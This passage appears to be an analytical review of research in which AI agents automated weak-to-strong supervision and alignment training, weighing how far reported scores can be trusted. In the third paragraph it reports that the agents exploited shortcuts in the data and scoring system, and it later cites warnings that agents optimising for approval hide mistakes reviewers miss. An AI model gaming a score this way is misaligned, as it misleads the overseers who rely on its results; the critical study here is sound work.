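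Anthropic describes the method used in the production trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the researchers' own account, it was EM posterior, which scored 0.78. If the researchers are right, the method that scored 0.97 remains untested at production scale.

### How much the scores can support

The agents could submit predictions for the test items as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. The highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than that method's true score. If 150 methods all had a true PGR of 0.80 and random error moved each score by about 0.05, the best score would be about 0.93 on average.

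The agents also exploited shortcuts in the data and the scoring system. The researchers therefore disqualified the entries where they caught this and ran the main search only on chat, where shortcuts were harder to find.

One of the simpler methods trains for two passes on the half of the weak labels with the highest confidence, then for three passes on all the labels at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68, almost three times the best score from the human-tuned methods, one of which also trained on confident labels. A better schedule could explain a gain that large, but the result calls for some caution because part of the gain may come from choosing among many runs by their test scores.

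Selection probably can't explain most of the best method's gain, because the method also scored 0.94 on maths. The methods the researchers describe are also only a few dozen lines long, which leaves little room for memorised answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines how much information about a validation set gets into a research agent's final strategy, and whether a failure to compress the strategy can expose overfitting. Choosing the best of 1,000 variants passes on at most about 10 bits. But a lucky training run can inflate the score of even a sound method. Rerunning the method with new random seeds and new test items would separate its real effect from luck.

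The agents probably found real improvements for this pair of models, but it is less likely that 0.97 measures them accurately. The evidence for larger models is much weaker. The researchers expect that some methods found on small models will not work on large ones, and that some approaches that failed here, such as those using reinforcement learning, might work with more capable students.

The search also needed true labels. The winning methods train on weak labels alone, but the agents identified them by scoring them against true labels. On a task that nobody can check, the agents would have no PGR to optimise. Anthropic hopes to find methods on checkable tasks and then use them on others, so the transfer results matter more than the top score on chat. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that if agents optimise for human approval on hard-to-check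 work, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

### Follow-up work

The code and data are public, but no one appears to have published an independent replication. The closest follow-up, partly from the same team, is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had agents train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The design addressed several weaknesses of the earlier study, although the task was not weak-to-strong supervision.

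The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and never saw the test examples. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. On all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that was hidden throughout the search. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The weak-to-strong search optimised a single score on chat preferences, although the test data came from several sources. Its methods might therefore have transferred better if its agents had worked on several grading tasks at once.

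*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a longer account of the same project, describes a later trial that came closer to production conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The data that produced the best result consisted of about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data sets. A weaker model can evidently help to train a stronger one, but this success didn't depend on the stronger model learning from the weaker one's fallible grades.
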